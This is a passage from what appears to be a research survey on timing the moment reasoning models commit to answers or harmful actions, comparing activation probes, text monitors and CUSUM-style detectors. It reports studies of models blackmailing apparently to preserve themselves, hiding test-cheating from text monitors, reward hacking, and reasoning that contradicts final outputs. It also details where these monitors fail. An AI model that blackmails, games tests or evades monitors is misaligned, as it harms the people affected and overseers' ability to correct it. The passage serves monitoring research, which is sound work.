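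The most direct test cuts the chain of thought after a given sentence, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The problems came from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (mathematics), a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). At each cut, they recorded the probability the model gave to its preferred answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in this probability the commitment boundary.

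The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. To test whether the text after the boundary still affected the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. But altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so changes to the reasoning after the boundary can still change the answer.

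Testing every sentence is too slow for live use, so the same researchers trained a small probe to recognize commitment from the model's activations as it writes. They measured the probe's detection delay on answers to problems, not on harmful decisions. On held-out MATH-500 traces, the median delay was 9% of the chain of thought for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3 and 30% for Gemma. The probe fired before the boundary in 6%, 2% and 16% of traces, respectively. On the other datasets, Qwen3 had the worst results, with a median delay of up to 47% and early alarms in up to 21% of traces.

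In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to look for shortcuts. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, 50 grade-school word problems twice, once unchanged and once with the correct answer added as a hint. They forced five answers every 30 tokens and counted the model as committed once four of the five matched its final answer. The median commitment came 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. The time of commitment separated hinted from unhinted traces with an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.93 on the 40 problems the model solved both with and without the hint.

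The hint stayed in the prompt during the test, so early commitment shows that the answer was available in the prompt. A text monitor that reads the prompt could also have found the hint. The method would be more useful for shortcuts that are hard to recognize in the text. However, it requires dozens of forced answers per trace, and Shen and colleagues propose it for audits, not as a live monitor.

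### Sampling continuations

A researcher can sample several continuations from the point where a trace is cut and check the answers they reach, rather than demand an answer immediately. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) sampled eight continuations from each tenth of a trace. They tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B. They define commitment as the first checkpoint at which at least six of the eight continuations reach the correct answer (seven for the models without thinking). On MATH-500, commitment came on average 25–48% of the way through the trace. Across mathematics, science and coding problems, 52–88% of the reasoning tokens came after commitment.

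Forcing an answer can make a model seem to settle later than it did. With only the first 10% of its reasoning, the larger Qwen3 model in thinking mode passed the sampling test on 70% of the MATH-500 problems, but its forced answer from the same traces was correct on just 34%. Wang and Zhu call this difference the detection–extraction gap. They attribute it to the added phrase, which they say interrupts a calculation and makes the model write down whatever partial result it has. Five different phrases all produced a gap, and it shrank to about five percentage points once the model had 70% of its reasoning.

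Sampling can place the point of commitment too early, because eight continuations are a small sample. If a model has an even chance of reaching the correct answer from every checkpoint, the probability that at least six of eight continuations are correct is 14% at any one checkpoint. The probability that this happens at least once over nine checkpoints is about 75%, so the test would usually find a commitment even though the model never settled on an answer.

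Passing once also doesn't guarantee that the answer will last. For the larger Qwen3 model in thinking mode, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer on MATH-500 fell from 81% at the midpoint of the trace to 68% near the end. Wang and Zhu also examined 29 problems that the smaller Qwen3 model got right when stopped early but wrong with its full reasoning. In the full traces, the model had found the correct answer and then replaced it.

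### One trace, two change points

One of Wang and Zhu's examples shows how this affects a measured delay. Qwen3-32B had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. Given the first 10% of its reasoning, the model reached −50 in all eight continuations. Its forced answer at that point was 50, and its forced answers stayed wrong through 80% of the trace.

Suppose the trace is 2,878 tokens long, this model's average on MATH-500, and a monitor for commitment raises its alarm at token 1,151, or 40% of the way through. Both tests run at 10% intervals through the trace.

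| Test for commitment | Estimated change point | Result for the alarm at token 1,151 |
|---|---|---|
| Six of eight continuations reach −50 | Token 288 | Correct, with a delay of 863 tokens |
| The forced answer is −50 and stays −50 | Token 2,590 or later | False alarm, at least 1,439 tokens early |

Both rows describe the same alarm and trace. A developer could therefore make the monitor look too slow or too quick to raise an alarm by choosing a different test for when the model has settled.

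The sampling test is closer to the idea that continuing rarely changes the outcome, but it can't distinguish an answer the model settled on during the trace from one it would have given anyway. Qwen3-32B might well reach −50 in eight out of eight fresh attempts, in which case nothing changed during the trace. Wang and Zhu tested this on the MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve. A majority vote over eight fresh attempts was right 88% of the time, and continuations from the first 10% of a trace were right 89% of the time. Much of the early "commitment" on these problems therefore reflects the model's ability to solve them without the partial trace. On GPQA-Diamond the partial reasoning contributed more, and voting over fresh attempts was 14–20 points less accurate than Wang and Zhu's early-stopping method.

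A researcher can correct for this by first sampling from the prompt alone, then looking for a rise above that baseline. Likewise, if an agent deletes a database in 95% of runs from the same prompt, the prompt nearly determines the outcome, and the delay should be counted from the first token.

### Tracking the margin between answers

The finite-answer theory of Zhang and colleagues, which defines commitment by a lasting lead for the eventual answer, avoids both forced answers and sampling. The margin between the two answers at each token is

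δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 352 problems. Most asked whether the sum of four numbers is even, and the rest asked which of two sums is larger. The model had to fill in a five-line template with the verdict on the last line. The researchers measured the distance from commitment to the point where a simple program can read the verdict. To count the model as committed, the main experiments required a margin of at least 2 in favor of the eventual answer, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

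| Task | Verdict readable at token (mean) | Mean distance | Median distance | Mean distance, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 37 | 31.1 | 36 (correct answers) | 13.7 |

The distance was positive on average in every condition, but its length varied a lot. In the even-or-odd tasks, a minority of long distances pulled the means well above the medians. In a second run with stricter control of the output format, the distances shrank to a few tokens. The fourth line of the original template states whether the total is even or odd, so a person reading along would see the verdict before the program detected it. The verbalization lag, counted to the first evidence in the text, is therefore shorter than these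 distances for at least some traces.

The margin tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In eight traces on the comparison task, the model committed to a wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before giving it. This makes the margin useful for monitoring, which aims to predict what the model will do.

For live use, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple substitute that marks the model as committed once the margin reaches 2 and the last three readings agree. On the even-or-odd tasks, it fired almost at the first token and predicted the final answer 51–52% of the time, no better than chance. On the comparison task, where the margin rarely changed sign, it was right 95% of the time. Rules tuned on similar traces reached 90–100% accuracy on held-out problems under the stricter templates. But those rules also required a set fraction of the response to be complete,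 which can't be checked during an agent's run because its length isn't known in advance.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a related measure to ordinary reasoning text. It used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into the words the model would predict from them. At each reasoning step, the study counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on general knowledge.

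The remaining 38% of steps can't all be counted as silent commitment, because a step is also a mismatch if the text contains the answer but the activations don't yet favor it. The text label turns positive as soon as the correct answer appears, even if the model is only listing its options. The measure also misses commitment to a wrong answer, because it tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own.

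Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from steps they call confabulated, in which the model keeps writing out deliberation but the probability of its answer hardly changes. These steps made up 58% of the mismatches they detected. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy practically unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, as one would expect if the model had already finished the useful reasoning.

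### Comparing repeated runs of an agent

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tests whether repeated runs of the same task become similar internally, because an agent searching for information has no short list of answers to compare. An agent built on Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require looking up and combining facts, ten times each. At every step, Mehta and Datta computed the average cosine similarity between the runs' last-token activations.

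When a question's activations at step 4 were more similar across runs, the number of steps the agent took varied less (r = −0.35). The pattern recurred in two other models and on a second set of questions. A classifier given three partial runs could predict whether the agent's behavior on a question would be stable or variable, with an AUROC of 0.81.

The measure did not distinguish correct answers from consistently wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the harder half of the questions, the measure's correlation with stable behavior disappeared (r = −0.02).

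Much of the link also arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations and go on to behave similarly. The overlap in retrieved text predicted stability better than the activations did (r = −0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the activations did not detectably improve the prediction.

Measuring delay also requires knowing the step at which a particular run became settled, which similarity across ten runs at step 4 doesn't show. This similarity didn't predict whether the runs would agree on an answer either (r = −0.13, not statistically significant). An operator could use it to identify tasks on which the agent tends to follow a similar course each time, but not to determine ν for a particular harmful run.

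### Sudden or gradual commitment

CUSUM assumes that the stream changes from one distribution to another at a single moment. The evidence that commitment works this way is strongest for calculations. In 3,119 traces of gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues found that the largest one-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Their method favors clear cases, because they dropped traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also placed the boundary at the largest rise, which every trace has, so finding a boundary in each one proves little. But neither choice alone would make the largest rise so much bigger than the next.

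Sampling many continuations from each point in a model's output shows that its likely final answer can change both gradually and abruptly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used change-point statistics to find tokens at which the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, sampling 200 continuations at each position. The distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with sharp changes in between, some of them at a single token. With only 20 samples per position, it was hard to tell real changes from sampling noise. The clean curves from 200 samples required 1.77 billion tokens in total, or roughly nine million per question and model.

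Commitment can also build without any decisive sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. They picked 40 chains of thought that adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each portion. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the chain of thought.

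A plausible reading is that a calculation is settled when the deciding number appears, while a bias sways many small judgments along the way. If a decision builds up gradually, its change point depends on the threshold the researcher picks. Even on Zhang and colleagues' simple comparison task, raising the required margin from 2 to 8 moved the average commitment point ten tokens later. Delays measured from such a point are hard to interpret without knowing how much they change with the threshold.

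### From answers to harmful intentions

Most of these measurements concern questions with one correct answer, and several of the methods depend on that. Computing a margin requires a short list of possible answers, and forcing an answer requires a question to ask the model. An agent asked mid-task whether it is about to delete the database might deny it or reconsider. The detection–extraction gap shows that forced answers can mislead even in arithmetic. An agent also receives new information from its tools, so a plan that looks settled at step 4 may change after an error message at step 5.

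Sampling continuations carries over best, because a researcher can restart a sandboxed agent from any point and count how many runs end in harm. Macar and colleagues did something similar in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail, apparently to protect itself. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. They estimated how much the final decision depended on each kind of sentence by comparing runs with and without its content.

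Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose an affair, had the larger effects. Macar and colleagues interpret these as the points where the model commits to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, although a text monitor might well flag them as the most alarming part of the transcript. The experiment shows that the method works on harmful decisions, but Macar and colleagues rank kinds of sentences by influence and don't report how many tokens pass between commitment and the threat.

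A model may also lean toward an answer early without having decided on it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's state just before it gave its recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs where Qwen3-8B went on to recommend walking, and in 5 of 6 where it recommended driving. On unrelated text, the reading was "walk" only 17% of the time.

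The sample is tiny, and rewording Jo's question to the tool changed its success rate on a control test from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16. Still, if the readings are right, some runs leaned toward the wrong answer until shortly before they gave the correct one. A monitor for harm that reacted to a similar leaning would stop agents that were about to behave well. To distinguish these agents from ones that would cause harm, a researcher has to continue the run many times from the moment of the alarm and see how often harm follows.

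## Text and activation monitors compared within a single response

A monitor can raise an early alarm only if it can predict from a partial chain of thought what the model will do. The most direct way to compare text monitors with probes is to give both growing portions of the same reasoning. But a probe can outperform a text monitor for reasons that have little to do with activations. It may have been trained on thousands of labelled examples while the text monitor had only a prompt, had access to the user's request when the text monitor did not, or raised more false alarms. A fair comparison gives both monitors the same labels and tokens and sets them to the same false-alarm rate. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* comes close in tests on agents, where it scores a probe, a zero-shot monitor and a trained text classifier on the same calls. The experiments on single responses all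 fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Easy and hard exam questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond. As the reasoning progressed, they used three methods to predict which of four options the model would finally choose:

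- **Probe.** A linear probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance. The researchers therefore trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far. They trained it on randomly cut portions of MMLU traces, labelled with the model's final answer.
- **Forced answer.** They cut the reasoning off and recorded the probability the model gave to each option.
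- **Text monitor.** Gemini 2.5 Flash, used zero-shot, read the question and the reasoning so far. It named the option the reasoning had settled on, or replied "N/A".

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. In one MMLU trace about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and worked through the four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

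They measured the gap by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table gives the average difference in slope from the text monitor.

| Model | Questions | Probe | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

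The difference almost disappears on hard questions for DeepSeek-R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS. It also can't be converted into a detection delay, because two accuracy curves that rise in parallel have a difference of zero even if one is far ahead of the other.

The probe and the text monitor received the same tokens, but only the probe was trained on labels. Training can't fully explain the MMLU gap, because forced answering uses no labels and also predicted the answer early. In terms of Gao's proposition about activations and text, forced answering is a reader that runs a copy of the monitored model. Its success shows that the question and the first lines of reasoning already contained enough information to predict the answer.

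The text monitor's instructions also limited its performance. Boppana and colleagues let it answer "N/A" to discourage it from solving the questions itself. A monitor allowed to guess could probably have predicted many of the recall answers from the question alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how late a model discloses its answer than of how early a text monitor could predict it. The researchers also compared the monitors' accuracy rather than their alarms at a fixed false-alarm rate.

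Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more performative on easy tasks. Consistent with this, the gap between probe and text monitor in the first half of the reasoning is smaller for smaller models, for which the same questions are harder. But Li and colleagues found that text and activations often agreed least in the settings where reasoning helped accuracy most. The two studies measure agreement differently, so neither refutes the other. Still, an operator can't assume that a text monitor will have a short detection delay just because the task is hard.

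### When the model changes course

Reasoning models sometimes backtrack, reconsider or announce a sudden realization. A text monitor could use these moments to time a decision if they reflected real changes of mind. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label these moments in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. They separated out the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

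These confident traces had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. This suggests that the changes partly track real uncertainty, but a roughly twofold difference falls short of the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

The order in which the text and the probe changed was less consistent. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of course in the text within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's leading probability. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as in other stretches, as expected if the text lagged behind the activations. The pattern did not hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the changes in the text seemed to come before the shifts in the probe. The results also varied substantially with the window and the size of shift, so they don't support subtracting a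 fixed lag from a text monitor's alarm time.

### Predicting an unsafe response

Chan and colleagues directly studied a harmful outcome, compliance with unsafe requests. They sent requests from three safety benchmarks to five open models whose developers had trained them to reason but had given them no further safety training. The monitors had to predict from the request and the chain of thought whether the model would refuse or comply. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, generated a new response from that point, and labeled the partial chain by whether that response refused or complied.

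The table gives F1 scores for one model, s1.1-7B, with 500 tokens of reasoning. F1 combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) with recall, and a perfect score is 100.

| Monitor | Trained on this task | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| ModernBERT | Yes | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
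| Benchmark's own harm classifier | No | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Guessing at the base rate | – | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

Chan and colleagues report that the probe's F1 averaged 13 points higher than that of the best alternative. They attribute most of the gap between the probe and the text classifiers to traces in which the reasoning consistently contradicts the final response. In these traces, the first clear evidence in the text may be the harmful response itself.

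Seven graduate students also tried the task on 60 examples and did worse than the probe. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe on the same 60 examples, even with the 100 labelled examples in its prompt.

This is a fairer comparison than the one in *Reasoning Theater*, because ModernBERT had the same labels as the probe and every monitor could read the request. Labels alone evidently don't produce a good text monitor. But ModernBERT is a small model and its scores varied widely between training runs, so its failure is weak evidence about what a stronger text classifier could learn. On a different set of prediction tasks, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that attention probes and word-frequency classifiers both did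 better on average than prompted language models. They tested only seven tasks, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that training accounts for part of the lead probes often have over zero-shot monitors.

Chan and colleagues did not match the monitors' false-alarm rates. They also treated a safe response as the positive case, so their F1 scores measure how well a monitor identifies refusals. Readers cannot work out the recall on harmful responses or the false-alarm rate from these scores.

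The comparison depends on the choice of threshold. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds. By this measure, the probe clearly beat the text classifiers on StrongReject for only two of the five models, s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, and roughly matched them for another two. For the distilled Llama model, the probe had a higher F1 than the benchmark's harm classifier applied paragraph by paragraph, but a smaller area under the curve (54.2 versus 61.1).

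Chan and colleagues applied the probe to partial reasoning from s1.1-7B. Its F1 rose roughly linearly, from 50 with none of the reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. They conclude that a reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. Even the score of 50 is close to what GPT-4.1-nano achieved with the complete reasoning. Before any reasoning exists, the probe's prediction can only depend on the request. The probe may have learned which requests this model tends to answer, which would help it predict the outcome but not detect a decision made during the response.

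Chan and colleagues ran only the probe on partial reasoning, so their study shows that a probe can predict unsafe responses early, but not how much earlier it does so than a text monitor.

Developers may also be able to narrow the gap by changing how they train the monitored model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the output beyond what the prompt provides. The paper tests this stage on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding this from a text monitor. After the extra stage, a text monitor's recall on the cheating solutions rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning explains little of this, since a model rewarded only for length reached a recall of 3.9%. In models without such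 hidden cheating, both text monitors and probes predicted unsafe behavior better after the new stage.

### What a curve of probe scores adds

A live probe produces a score at every token, and the shape of the score curve might contain information that a single score lacks. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

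They first had to make the curve steady enough to use, because the score of a probe that read only the latest token moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the highest value so far of each number inside the probe and computed the score from these maxima. At the end of the reasoning, these probes predicted harmful responses with an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the last token. The drawback for sequential detection is that each reading now repeats earlier evidence, which violates CUSUM's assumption that readings are independent.

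Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarized the whole curve with features such as its slope, its variance, its final value relative to its peak, and the longest stretch above 0.7. A second classifier combined these features into a prediction, which they compared with the probe's final reading in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

| AUROC of the final reading | Combinations | Average gain from the curve |
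|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 |

The curve improved the prediction most where the probe was weak. Where the probe was already good, the curve made no difference on average, and it made the prediction significantly worse in 14 combinations.

The gains for weak probes come partly from the second classifier's training data, not only from the shape of the curve. That classifier was trained on the models' actual behavior, whereas the original probe was usually trained on existing examples of harmful text placed in a template. In one test on Gemma-4-12B, the final reading had an AUROC of 0.307, worse than guessing. Using the curve raised this to 0.802, but reversing the ranking alone would have given 0.693.

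For harmful responses, the most informative features described where the curve ended. These features are useful for reviewing a finished chain of thought, but a live monitor can't identify the last reading in advance, so the researchers also tested the method on partial reasoning.

| Share of reasoning seen | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful response | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
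| AUROC, wrong mathematical answer | 0.857 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.842 |

The median chain of thought in the harm tests was 592 tokens long, so 5% is about 30 tokens. An AUROC of 0.906 at that point probably reflects the request more than the reasoning, especially because the features include the probe's scores on the prompt. The remaining 95% of the reasoning raised the AUROC by only 0.038.

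Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked three language models to predict harm from the complete chain of thought. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, lower than those of most of the pooled probes. But these text monitors were not trained on the task and did not see the user's request, while the probes processed both the request and the reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using activations and how much comes from labels and context.

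In one test, the researchers fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% on safe responses. They selected 508 cases in which the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, where a probe should be most useful. The final reading caught 38.4% of these cases and the curve caught 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A probe with a high overall AUROC can therefore still miss most of the cases that are hardest to spot in the text. The test didn't include a text monitor, so it doesn't show how many of the 508 cases a good one would have caught.

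### Signals that fade and signals that arrive late

All of these methods are more useful if the signal persists once it appears. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that whether it persists depends on the model. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task), mixed with ordinary instructions in varying proportions. They then used a probe to estimate the probability of reward hacking at every token of the reasoning.

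In Llama, the probability was high early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen, it rose toward the end. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the share of training examples that showed reward hacking. The probability rose late when the share was 5% or 10%, and was more evenly spread across the reasoning when the share was higher. Each pattern persisted across reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens.

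Wilhelm and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish a model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and they labeled every token from the first model as hacking. A peak in these curves therefore shows where in the reasoning the two models differ most clearly, but it doesn't show when a model decided to cheat. The curves are also averages over many prompts, so Qwen's gradual rise could consist of sudden jumps that come at different times in different responses.

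The study also does not establish that a probe is faster than a text monitor. The only text-based judge was GPT-4o, which labelled completed answers, and the researchers used its labels as the ground truth. The probe's verdict was also available only at the end, because it came from averaging the probe's scores over the whole span.

Still, the patterns matter for the choice of alarm rule. CUSUM suits a change that lasts, so it can handle a signal like Qwen's, although the alarm will come late in the response. A fading signal is more difficult. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cheating response supplies 0.1 nats of evidence per token for the first 64 tokens, and that the evidence then turns slightly negative. The total peaks at 6.4 nats. A threshold of 4.6, enough under the textbook assumptions to guarantee an ARL of 100 tokens, triggers an alarm at about token 47. A threshold of 6.9,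 for an ARL of 1,000, typically never triggers one.

An operator who knows that the signal begins with the response can do better than CUSUM, which allows extra false alarms in order to catch changes that might start later. A running total from the first token, without resets, would also reach 4.6 at about token 47. The chance that a harmless response ever reaches that threshold is at most e^(−4.6), or about 1%. The running total would be a poor choice for Qwen, whose signal arrives late.

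## Sequential detectors tested on token and agent-step streams

Researchers have tested CUSUM and competing detectors on recorded streams with a known change point, counting the observations from that point to the alarm. The streams came from hallucinated text and from agents whose failures they deliberately triggered. They have also used similar rules to steer mathematical reasoning. None of the studies below uses a model's decision to cause harm as the change point, so their delays show how detection rules behave on realistic scores, but not how soon a monitor would catch an agent that has settled on a harmful action.

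### Hallucinated text

Itkin ran the most complete test, reported in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The change point is the first marked token. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contain a hallucination, and the other 1,757 form the clean stream used to measure false alarms.

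Every detector received the same 33 measurements per token, such as text statistics and the probabilities the generating model assigned to its own words. Itkin set each threshold so that the detector averaged one false alarm per 100 clean tokens, an ARL of 100.

| Detector | Delay among caught onsets (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 | 40% |
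| Recurrent network with a plain threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| Lorden's lower bound | 1.3 | – |

A recurrent network keeps a memory across tokens, so it can accumulate evidence even without CUSUM. Itkin also tried the textbook method of fitting normal distributions to the measurements and running CUSUM on their likelihood ratio. Detection took about 41 tokens because normal distributions fit these measurements poorly. The lower bound of 1.3 tokens is calculated from the same normal distributions, but an estimate that assumes no particular distribution gives a similar 1.6.

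Hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, so an alarm after 11.5 tokens comes at about the end of an average passage. By then, a user reading along would already have seen the false claim.

### Why delay among caught cases misleads

The recurrent network with CUSUM has the shortest delay in the table and also the lowest recall. A detector can shorten its average delay by catching only the easy cases. Suppose ten texts each contain a hallucination. Monitor A catches two of them 5 tokens after the hallucination starts and misses the rest. Monitor B catches the same two after 5 tokens and four more after 20. B does at least as well as A on every text, yet its average delay among caught cases is 15 tokens and A's is 5.

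One remedy is to count each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text. A's average delay is then 49 tokens and B's is 33, which ranks them correctly. On this measure, Itkin reports delays of 56–66 tokens, about five times the 11–13 tokens for the recurrent detectors when only caught onsets are counted. The delay assigned to a miss depends on how much text remains, so these figures don't carry over to longer or shorter texts.

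Itkin also counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. This probably explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 19% of onsets at an ARL of 50 but 32% at the stricter ARL of 200. It raised fewer false alarms at 200, so fewer texts had one before the hallucination began.

An ARL of 100 allows about one false alarm per 100 tokens, and the texts average only 126 tokens, so some of the detections may be luck. Suppose the onset comes halfway through such a text and a detector raises alarms at random at that rate. Its first alarm would fall in the second half about 25% of the time, with an average delay of 28 tokens, or 54 tokens if each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the text. This estimate is rough, since real onsets vary and real false alarms cluster, but the logistic regression results are so close to it that they provide little evidence that the detector reacts to hallucinations.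 Chance is a poor explanation for the other detectors' shorter delays. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean texts, an operator would need an ARL above 10,000, and recall would probably be much lower.

### A better score or more accumulation

Itkin split the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens into three parts:

- Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees, a better score for each token, saved 12.9 tokens.
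- Adding CUSUM to the boosted trees saved another 4.5.
- Replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved 1.9, which is within the statistical noise.

About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from a better score and about a quarter from accumulation. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, the gain from accumulation was similar, at 3.4 tokens. The split counts delay only for onsets the detectors caught, so differences in recall could distort it.

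The recurrent network's score captured 0.78 nats per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 in the measurements. The formula ln(100)/0.78 predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the actual delay. Successive scores were strongly correlated, but the standard correction for this correlation was much less accurate, predicting a delay of 126 tokens.

Itkin then tried to capture more of the evidence. In one attempt, he had the generating model write five more versions of each text and measured how much they contradicted each sentence. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence to the measurements but didn't shorten the delay, partly because hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones more in the spread of the measurements than in their averages. The shift in the averages accounts for only 0.40 nats. Itkin suggests that activation probes might supply measurements with a larger shift, but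 did not test any.

### Stopping or redoing a chain of thought

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop thinking. After each reasoning step, the method makes the model answer and computes the answer's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words and low when it is confident. The change point is the step where the entropy drops sharply and stays low. The researchers used 100 traces to estimate the entropy distributions before and after the drop. CUSUM ends the reasoning when the evidence of a drop reaches a threshold.

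A late alarm wastes tokens, and an early one cuts the model off while its answer is still unreliable. Across three models and three hard benchmarks in mathematics and science, CUSUM averaged 63.06% accuracy, about 1.3 points below the 64.3% average without early stopping. The reported token saving was 11.1%, though the paper's own token counts average out to a saving of about 10%. CUSUM also reduced the running time on one set of competition problems from 504 to 419 seconds, including the time for the forced answers.

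The paper evaluates the rule by accuracy and token use but does not measure its delay. Some indirect evidence suggests that the delay was long. In the traces used for calibration, the entropy drop came 30–34% of the way through easy problems and 52–56% of the way through hard ones. If the benchmark problems behaved like the hard ones, nearly half of the reasoning came after the drop, and the rule cut only a small part of it.

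CUSUM was more accurate than two simpler rules with similar savings. Stopping at the first highly confident answer gave 59.78% accuracy, and stopping once successive answers agreed gave 58.70%. A plausible reason is that entropy sometimes dips briefly while the model is still exploring, and a single low reading isn't enough to trigger CUSUM. But the rules use different signals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of accumulation as Itkin's does.

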